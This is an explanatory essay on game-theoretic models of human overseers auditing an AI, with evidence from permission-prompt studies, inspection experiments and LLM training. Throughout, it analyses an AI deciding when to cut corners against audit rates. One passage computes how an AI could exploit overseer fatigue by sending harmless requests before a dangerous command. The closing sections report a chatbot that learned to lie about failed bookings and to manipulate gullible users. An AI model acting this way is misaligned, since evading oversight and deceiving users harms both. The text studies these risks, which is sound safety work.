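Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which can be about anything uncertain, including another player's next move. A rational player forms such beliefs and then picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, a 1997 book chapter, explains the crucial premise that no principle of rationality determines what a player should believe about the others. Their goals, whether they are rational, and whether they think she is rational are all questions of fact, which she should answer from all the evidence she has about how they behave. Rational players can therefore choose strategies that don't form a Nash equilibrium.

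Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. In the audit game, an AI with this information should not settle on the belief that the human audits half of all jobs. If it believed that, it would comply, and the human could work this out and would have no reason to audit. Harsanyi adds that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt that the others are completely rational.

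In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul describe a result by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce that applies when rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The players then choose strategies that remain after repeatedly deleting those that no rational player would use. In the audit game, this deletes nothing, because every action is a best response to one of the other player's actions. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore compatible with every audit rate from 0% to 100%.

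Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gets further by adding a *common prior*, the assumption that the players would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their choices must then form a *correlated equilibrium*. One can picture a chance device that privately suggests an action to each player, where nobody gains by ignoring a suggestion if the others follow theirs. Let $p_{ac}$ be the probability that the human audits and the AI complies, and let $n$ stand for no audit and $x$ for a cut corner. The four requirements, one for each suggestion, form a chain:

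$$p_{ac}\le 4p_{ax}\le 2p_{nx}\le \tfrac12\,p_{nc}\le p_{ac}$$

The first inequality, for instance, means that a human who receives the suggestion to audit thinks a cut corner likely enough to justify the cost. Because the chain ends where it began, all its terms are equal, and the probabilities have to be 4/15, 1/15, 2/15 and 8/15 in the order in which they appear. She audits one job in three and the AI cuts corners on one in five, exactly as in the Nash equilibrium. (Many other games have correlated equilibria that are not Nash equilibria.)

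So Harsanyi's side can produce a definite number for this game, but only with the common prior. Aumann defends that assumption by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing, and he concedes that very little follows without it. In one of his examples, both players of a zero-sum game expect to win 3 on average because each expects to outguess the other. The common prior is a strong assumption for an auditor and an AI, because nothing in the AI's training ensures that it would share her expectations if it had her information.

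Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, try to justify the common prior instead of assuming it. They imagine an outside observer who offers the players bets that their choices commit them to accepting. If the observer can win from the group without risking a loss, the group has behaved irrationally. Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome passes this test exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, and that the players should act as if they shared a prior. In the audit game all four outcomes pass, so the test rules out none of them on any single job. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that Bayesian rationality must lead to correlated equilibrium.

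Kadane and Larkey's position has its own difficulty in saying what the probability means. Bayesians usually define a person's probability by the bets she would take, but Aumann and Dreze (2005) point out in *Assessing Strategic Risk* that offering someone a bet on an opponent's choice may change that choice, a problem that does not arise with bets on rain. Suppose an experimenter lets the auditor take a ticket instead of making her usual decision. The ticket pays her 1 if the AI has cut a corner and 0 otherwise, and if she takes it she does not audit and bears none of the harm. Whatever the AI does, she does at least as well with the ticket as with either of her usual options. An AI that knows this will expect no audits and cut every corner, so the experimenter would measure a probability of 100%, compared with 20% in the equilibrium without tickets.

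Aumann and Dreze repair the definition of a player's probabilities by using only her preferences among the strategies she actually has, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over both. If those preferences are consistent, some set of probabilities for the opponent's choices represents them. This supports Kadane and Larkey's claim that one may assign such probabilities, but doesn't settle which ones to assign.

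A harder objection concerns how a player could arrive at these probabilities. Banks, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, quotes a version from Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook. To predict the others, a player imagines being in their position. But they can't decide until they have predicted what this player will do, which is what the player was trying to work out in the first place. Myerson concludes that the player has to solve everyone's decision problem at once, as game theory does.

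### Adversarial risk analysis

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a different approach in 2009. *Adversarial risk analysis* takes one decision-maker's point of view and models the opponent's reasoning to predict the opponent's choice. The opponent's decision becomes a random node in the decision-maker's problem, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, write mostly about defenders and attackers. To apply their method to oversight, take the AI's side and let the human auditor be the opponent:

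1. Draw both players' decisions in one diagram, then turn the human's decision into a chance node.
2. Write down her decision problem as she sees it, including her payoffs and her probabilities for what the AI will do.
3. Put a probability distribution on every part of that problem that the analyst does not know.
4. Draw many samples from those distributions and find her best action in each. The frequencies of her actions become the chance node's table.
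5. Find the AI's best policy against the table.

If $U(d,x)$ is her utility when the AI does $d$ and she does $x$, and $\Pi(d)$ is her probability that the AI does $d$, the probability that she does $a$ is

$$\pi(a)=\Pr\Big(a=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{d}U(d,x)\,\Pi(d)\Big)$$

Both $U$ and $\Pi$ are random here, because the analyst is unsure of them.

Suppose the analyst knows that missing a cut corner lowers the auditor's payoff by 5, but thinks that an audit could lower it by anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely, depending on how busy the auditor is. If the auditor's probability of a cut corner is *c*, she audits when the loss from auditing is below 5*c*. The analyst guesses that *c* is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. If *c* is 10%, the auditor audits when the loss is below 0.5, which has a probability of 25%. If *c* is 30%, she audits when it is below 1.5, which has a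 probability of 75%. The analyst enters the average, 50%, in the chance node, and the AI should comply.

The guesses of 10% and 30% start a regress. The analyst can ask the auditor about her workload, but *c* is her belief about the AI's choice. A thoughtful auditor would work out *c* by solving the AI's problem, which depends on how often the AI expects her to audit. The analyst then needs a distribution for what the auditor thinks the AI believes about her, another for what the auditor thinks the AI thinks she believes, and so on.

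The regress does not start if the overseer sees the AI's choice before making her own. Banks and colleagues show that the analyst then needs only the overseer's payoffs and her probabilities for what follows, and that the answer matches the game-theoretic one for players with private information. Suppose the auditor learns the AI's rate *c* of cutting corners before she sets her own rule. With the same uncertainty about costs, she audits a share 2.5*c* of jobs. The AI then gets *c*(2 − 15*c*) per job on average, so it does best by cutting corners on one job in fifteen. Publishing an AI's tested error rate would therefore make its auditors easier to model, if they believe the figure.

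When the two choose without seeing each other's choice, the analyst has to end the regress somewhere.

### Stopping at past behaviour

The simplest method is to count the overseer's past actions. Banks and colleagues suggest starting with a small imaginary count for each action and adding the real counts. With one imaginary audit and one imaginary skipped audit, an auditor who has checked 50 of the last 100 jobs has a 51/102, or 50%, chance of checking the next. Counting requires a history of play, and on Kadane and Larkey's view the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more than it does in conventional game theory.

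Counting assumes that the human will go on as before, so it suits an auditor who follows a checklist or has not yet noticed that the AI has changed. It becomes unreliable when she responds to the AI's behaviour. If she stops auditing because the AI now always complies, an AI that keeps counting will need 52 jobs in a row without an audit before its estimate falls below one third and it starts cutting corners.

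If the overseer and the AI each count the other's past actions and choose the best response to that record, the overall frequencies of their actions approach a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, which the audit game meets. Their behaviour on any particular day may still be far from the equilibrium, because each repeats one action until the other's record has changed enough to make another action better.

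### Stopping after a few levels

*Level-k reasoning*, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the 1990s, limits how many steps of "she thinks that it thinks" a player takes. A level-0 player acts without thinking about the other. A level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Starting from a human who audits half of all jobs, the audit game gives:

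| Level | Player | Expects | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | – | Audits half of all jobs |
| 1 | AI | Audits on half of all jobs | Always complies |
| 2 | Human | An AI that always complies | Never audits |
| 3 | AI | No audits | Cuts every corner |
| 4 | Human | An AI that cuts every corner | Audits every job |
| 5 | AI | An audit on every job | Always complies |

Level 5 repeats level 1, so the predictions cycle and never settle, however many steps the analyst takes. An analyst who stops at level 1 predicts that the AI will always comply, but two steps later would predict that it will always cut corners.

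The analyst therefore needs evidence about how far people actually reason. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) accordingly recommends solving for levels 1, 2 and 3. Even at these low levels, the AI's payoff in the audit game depends on the human's actual level. A level-3 AI gets 2 on every job if the human is at level 2, but loses 1 per job on average if she is at level 0.

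The predictions also depend on the fixed habit assumed for the level-0 AI. A level-2 AI expects a level-1 human, who expects a level-0 AI. If the level-0 AI is assumed to cut corners on half of all jobs, the human audits every job and the level-2 AI complies. If it is assumed to cut corners on one job in ten, she never audits and the level-2 AI cuts corners on every job.

This instability comes from the conflict of interest. If the two players share a payoff, as in the shutdown games, each new level is a best response to the one before, so it never lowers that payoff. With finitely many rules to choose from, the players' rules eventually stop changing, provided an indifferent player keeps her old rule. The result still depends on the starting point, as it did in the File Deletion Game.

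Banks and colleagues think it more natural to stop where the analyst has no further information and to treat all possibilities there as equally likely. The AI's best choice still depends on where that point is. If the analyst has no idea what the auditor believes about the AI, *c* could be anything from 0 to 1. The auditor audits when *c* is above one fifth, so the chance of an audit is 80% and the AI complies. If instead the auditor has no idea what audit rate the AI expects, she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it expects a rate below one third and cuts the corner. One third is above her one-fifth threshold, so she audits every job and the AI again complies. One level further on, she supposes that the AI has no idea what she believes. She then thinks it expects audits on 80% of jobs and complies, so she never audits, and the real AI should cut the corner on every job.

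### Stopping at an equilibrium

An equilibrium ends the regress by requiring each player to be right about how often the other chooses each action. In the audit game this gives an audit rate of one third. The human can produce this rate without randomizing. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that players with small private differences in their payoffs can look random to others while each makes a definite choice. If the cost of an audit varies from 0 to 2 and only the human knows each day's cost, she can audit whenever it is below 2/3, which happens on a third of all days. This is her best rule if the AI cuts corners on two jobs in fifteen.

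The equilibrium assumes that the overseer and the AI know each other's incentives and have an accurate idea of each other's behaviour. Aumann writes that the usual justification for a Nash equilibrium sounds to many people "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling." Each player should play her part only if she expects the other to, and the other's reason is the same. Banks and colleagues add that people in experiments often do not behave as game theory prescribes, and that when a game has several equilibria, the two players may aim for different ones. An equilibrium is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of auditors who have worked with an AI for a long time and know its record than to that of auditors in their first week.

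An analyst can keep the equilibrium reasoning but drop the assumption that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. In what Banks and colleagues call a mirroring argument, the analyst works out the equilibrium that the opponent would calculate from her own beliefs, then chooses the best response to her strategy in it. Suppose the AI's penalty is 4 but the auditor believes it is 8. In the equilibrium she calculates, she audits one job in five. An AI that knows about her mistake should cut corners on every job, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 per job. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), which studies how to route convoys past ambushes, suggests this approach instead of level-k reasoning when the opponent is also uncertain and has to learn.

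### Stopping at a noisy equilibrium

A quantal response equilibrium keeps the requirement that beliefs fit together but lets both players make mistakes. If each follows the logistic rule of the noisily rational human, the audit rate *q* and the corner-cutting rate *c* must satisfy

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5c-1)/\beta}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-6q)/\beta}}$$

Here 5*c* − 1 is the human's expected gain from auditing, and with a penalty of 8 the AI's 2 − 6*q* becomes 2 − 10*q*. Solving the equations numerically gives these rates:

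| Noise β | Audits, penalty 4 | Corners cut, penalty 4 | Audits, penalty 8 | Corners cut, penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| 1 | 54% | 23% | 40% | 12% |
| 10 | 53% | 47% | 53% | 42% |

With almost no noise, the heavier penalty changes only the audit rate, as Tsebelis argued. With moderate noise, the penalty also halves corner-cutting, which is closer to what Rauhut and Junker saw in their laboratory games. Unlike level-k reasoning, the model gives a stable prediction for the audit game.

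A modeller might reasonably assume that only the human makes mistakes. If her β is 1 and the AI always picks its best action, she still audits one job in three when the penalty is 4, but the AI cuts corners on only 6% of jobs. Her mistakes include audits that aren't quite worth doing, so fewer cut corners are enough to keep her auditing at that rate.

The model assumes that the auditor knows how often the AI cuts corners on average and that her mistakes become rarer as they become more serious. It fails if she has not yet learned a new AI's habits, or if the AI can influence her mistakes, for example by sending so many requests that she stops reading them. Haile and colleagues proved that the model can fit almost any behaviour if the noise is chosen freely, so the value of β has to come from other data on similar people in similar tasks.

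### Being unsure how she reasons

An analyst who does not know which account fits the overseer can assign each a probability. Banks and colleagues call this *concept uncertainty* and distinguish it from chance and from uncertainty about the opponent's goals. Suppose the auditor is equally likely to keep auditing half of all jobs as before, to follow the equilibrium rate of one third, or to reason at level 2 and never audit. The average audit probability is about 28%, so on a single job the AI does better by cutting the corner. If the analyst replaces the level-2 auditor with a level-4 auditor, who audits every job, the average rises to 61% and the AI does better by complying.

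## Do real overseers behave like fixed rules, learners or players?

An overseer's past commands do not show how she reasons. If she has audited half of all jobs for a year, she may be following a checklist, repeating a habit, or choosing sensibly against an AI whose conduct has stayed the same. These explanations predict different behaviour only when her circumstances change, so a test has to vary those circumstances.

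### A test for agents

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that fits a pipe exactly is ideal for blocking the water, but it is not an agent because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

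The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides to the opposite side from the one it chose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, it will choose left. It can learn about the change from repeated trials, so a slow learner can pass the test given enough time.

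Kenton and colleagues also check why a system responds. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese was. A system whose behaviour still depended on the cheese's location would be reacting to the cheese without pursuing it.

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would still switch on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat a trained AI with frozen parameters the same way.

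People usually adapt when the consequences of their actions change, partly because one can tell them what has changed. But Kenton and colleagues note that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others, so this test of agency has to be applied to a person in a particular job. An auditor who works through a checklist resembles a thermostat, and the company that writes the checklist resembles the thermostat's designers. A modeller might therefore treat the auditor as a chance node when predicting next week's audits, and the company as a player when predicting next year's.

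### Testing an overseer

In the simplest version of the experiment, the experimenter swaps the overseer's buttons, so that "approve" now halts the AI, and tells her about the swap. Almost anyone would start pressing the other button. This would show that she chooses commands for their effects, but not that her rule depends on the AI's policy. To test that, the experimenter has to change the AI's policy as well.

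Suppose volunteers play the human in the audit game, where an audit is worthwhile if the AI cuts corners on more than 20% of jobs. The AI has cut corners on 30 of the first 100 jobs, and the volunteers have audited all 100. The experimenter now lowers the AI's rate to 10% and tells half of the volunteers.

| Kind of overseer | If she hears about the change | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule | Keeps auditing | Keeps auditing |
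| Trusts only her own record | Stops after about 100 more jobs | Stops after about 100 more jobs |
| Strategic player | Stops at once | Keeps auditing until her findings reveal the change |

The learner in the second row stops when her record shows about 40 cut corners in 200 jobs, or 20%. A third group should keep playing with nothing changed, because people may also change their habits out of boredom or fatigue. The experimenter could tell some volunteers that nobody will act on their audits any more. A volunteer who still audits more when the AI seems dangerous is responding to the AI, but not because of what an audit achieves.

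An overseer who learns may not end up with a best response. Suppose the AI returns to cutting corners on 30% of jobs after she has stopped auditing. If the harm takes years to come to light, her record doesn't change and she never resumes auditing. She loses 1.5 per job on average, but would lose only 1 if she audited every job. She is not a fixed-rule overseer, because her rule changed with experience, but she is not a strategic one either, because that rule is no longer a best response.

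An overseer's behaviour can also change without her learning anything, for example if she pays less attention to each successive request. A modeller can still represent her with a chance node by making the number of earlier requests one of its parents. The node's conditional probability table then stays fixed even as her behaviour changes.

### Developers who approve an AI's commands

Evidence of this kind of drift comes from Claude Code, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission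 prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

A fixed refusal rate of 13.6% would miss this decline. Whether the decline was a mistake depends on what the testers had at stake. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes a developer ten seconds and always reveals a danger, while approving a dangerous command means ten hours of repairs. Reading is worthwhile if more than one prompt in 3,600 is dangerous. Fifty harmless prompts are too few to show that the rate is lower than that. Adding one imaginary dangerous prompt and one imaginary safe one to the record gives an estimated rate of 1/52, or about 2%. A developer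 working on her own project should therefore keep reading. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so approving prompts without reading them may have been close to a best response.

The decline may also partly reflect differences between people, because testers who had seen more than 50 prompts by then may have been the fastest workers. Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. Even so, testers refused only 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session.

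If real overseers tire in this way, an AI that wants a dangerous command approved has a reason to send harmless requests first. In the audit game, the AI gets 2 if the human misses its misconduct and −4 if she catches it. With these payoffs, an early attempt is worth 0.83 × 2 − 0.17 × 4 = 0.98, and an attempt after 50 prompts is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7. The AI in the experiment did not use this strategy, since the researchers chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. The figures show a weakness that an AI could exploit, but not how people would respond once they suspected it of doing so.

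Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for safe, routine commands, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to save their attention for decisions where it matters more, as a player with limited time would. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also created a rule that approves shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A user who does this chooses a policy once and then acts as a fixed-rule overseer.

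In August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default, and it now reviews each action in place of the user. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the company acted as the thermostat's designers do, because it changed how oversight works after learning how users behaved.

### How supervision changes with experience

Earlier data from the same product suggest that users supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the AI), compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

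Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the AI work and step in when something goes wrong. A chance node that represented only approvals would make oversight appear to decline as users gain experience.

However, the interruptions do not show that users were guarding against misconduct. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The figures also may not describe how a typical person changes. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed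 from the others from the start.

If people relax as automation becomes more reliable, they should intervene less as an AI improves. When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have behaved like learners or players who saw less need to step in, but interventions could also have fallen because the AI gave them fewer reasons to correct it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the AI's visible errors the same and vary only what users believed about its reliability.

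How much an overseer gets involved also seems to depend on the task's difficulty. In data from other companies' use of Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Overseers may therefore be least involved in the tasks that are hardest to check.

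### Inspectors in the laboratory

Laboratory inspection games give better evidence on whether people act as players, because the experimenter controls the payoffs. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play for real money. Half of them could steal 5 points from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector. Inspectors lost 5 points for each inspection and received 10 if it revealed a theft. The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in fifteen rounds and 25 in the other fifteen. One experiment began with the low fine and a second with the high one.

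In equilibrium, the higher fine should change only the inspectors' behaviour, as in the audit game. The table compares the equilibrium with the range of the middle half of rounds in each of the two experiments.

| | Low fine, equilibrium | Low fine, observed | High fine, equilibrium | High fine, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 50% | 54–72% | 50% | 33–52% |
| Inspections | 83% | 48–64% | 20% | 31–56% |

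The inspectors inspected less when the fine was higher, which a fixed-rule model would not predict, but the drop was far smaller than the equilibrium predicts. The higher fine also deterred theft.

Neither the inspectors nor the potential thieves gave a best response to what the other group was doing. With the high fine, an inspection rate of 31% would be enough to make theft lose 2.75 on average (5 − 0.31 × 25 = −2.75), yet at least a third of the potential thieves usually stole. With the low fine, theft was common enough to make inspecting profitable on average, but only about half of the inspectors inspected.

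Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who knew nothing about their opponents' payoffs. Each simulated player averaged what it had encountered in earlier rounds and chose the better option on that basis. Without randomness, their average behaviour was close to the equilibrium, though it swung widely from round to round. When random noise made up about half the weight in each decision, the simulation produced rates similar to the participants'. The participants therefore resembled noisy learners, but the evidence is indirect because Rauhut and Junker compared the simulations with overall rates rather than with each person's sequence of choices.

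Other experiments also find that penalties affect the people they are aimed at. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) found that fines reduced non-compliance in an inspection game. *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025) reports a game with 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan, in which inspectors could choose between a thorough audit and a cheaper one that detected less. Inspectors chose the cheaper audit in more than 60% of rounds, but firms still complied far more than the theory predicted for risk-neutral players.

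Habit explains much of that compliance. Baris and colleagues found that a firm's current compliance was the best predictor of its future compliance. A thorough inspection raised compliance, but the effect disappeared within about three rounds. A single fine had no significant immediate effect, while a history of fines had a modest one. A player who understood the incentives would have no reason to forget an inspection after three rounds, so the firms' behaviour also looks more like learning with a short memory.

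People may also care about why a penalty is high. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three to play a single game. One member could take money meant for a charity, and another could pay to raise the chance of detecting this from 25% to as much as 85%. The first member knew the size of the fine but not the chance of detection. A participant chose the fine in some groups, and a computer drew it at random in others.

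The enforcers paid for more detection at higher fines when a person had chosen the fine, but not when the computer had drawn it. In the audit game and in Rauhut and Junker's experiments, higher fines had the opposite effect. One likely reason for the difference is that these enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone. An enforcer who cared only about money would always have picked the cheapest option, so those who paid for more must have had some other motive. A high fine set on purpose may have signalled to them that the offence mattered. People rarely chose high fines, so the finding rests on few cases at the top of the scale, with 23 groups at the second-highest fine and four at the highest.

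The potential takers did not anticipate this. Friehe and colleagues paid them for correct guesses about the chance of detection at each possible fine. On average, the guesses hardly changed with the fine. About a third of the takers expected more detection at higher fines, about a third expected less, and the rest expected no change or gave answers with no pattern.

In all these experiments, the inspected party was also human and had little information about the inspector. An AI that had read thousands of an auditor's past decisions could predict her far better than these participants predicted each other. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how human auditors behave than of how a capable AI would respond to them.

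### Training an AI against each kind of human

An AI trained with a wrong model of people can work less well with real ones. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They trained some AI partners with a fixed model fitted to recordings of people, and others by self-play, in which an AI practises with copies of itself and can settle on habits that people don't share. The self-play partners worked very well together but did worse with real people than the partners trained with the human model.

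In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an AI to play the same game without using recordings of people. It practised with many different AI players, some of them only partly trained, and did better with real people than an AI trained against a model fitted to human data. The variety of practice partners had made it less dependent on its partner following any one rule.

Misjudging a partner in a cooperative game wastes some effort, but an AI that gains by misleading the human can also exploit a fixed model of her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn approval from simulated users, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and judged the replies. In each round, the chatbot talked with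 new users and then trained on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. The simulated users responded to what the chatbot said but never learned how its policy had changed, so they were fixed-rule overseers.

The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few cycles. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted support for these, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

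The lie about the ticket works because the simulated user rates the conversation straight away and never takes the trip. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport and might then distrust every confirmation from the chatbot. Training with users who remember would make this lie less rewarding, but would do little to prevent harm that users never trace back to the chatbot.

The chatbot also learned whom to manipulate. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly.

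An invented example shows how little extra reward is needed to favour targeting. Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and approve 90% of harmful replies and 10% of proper ones, while everyone else approves 10% of harmful replies and 90% of proper ones. A chatbot that always replies properly gets approval 88.4% of the time, one that always replies harmfully gets it 11.6% of the time, and one that replies harmfully only to gameable users gets it 90% of the time. Targeting raises approval only when the chatbot can see what kind of user it has, so if the modeller averages all users into a single table and hides their backgrounds from the chatbot, proper replies are clearly best.

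Having so few gameable users also makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. Mixing in safety data had little effect on its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when that data made up three quarters of the total.

Williams and colleagues also added a second overseer, a language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. The filter also followed a fixed rule. A human reviewer who noticed the new pattern could change that rule, but the chatbot might then learn to exploit another gap.

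Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the setting where users enjoyed the harmful choices they made. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Those annotators were harder to target than ordinary users, because a model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but not which annotators are the most gullible.
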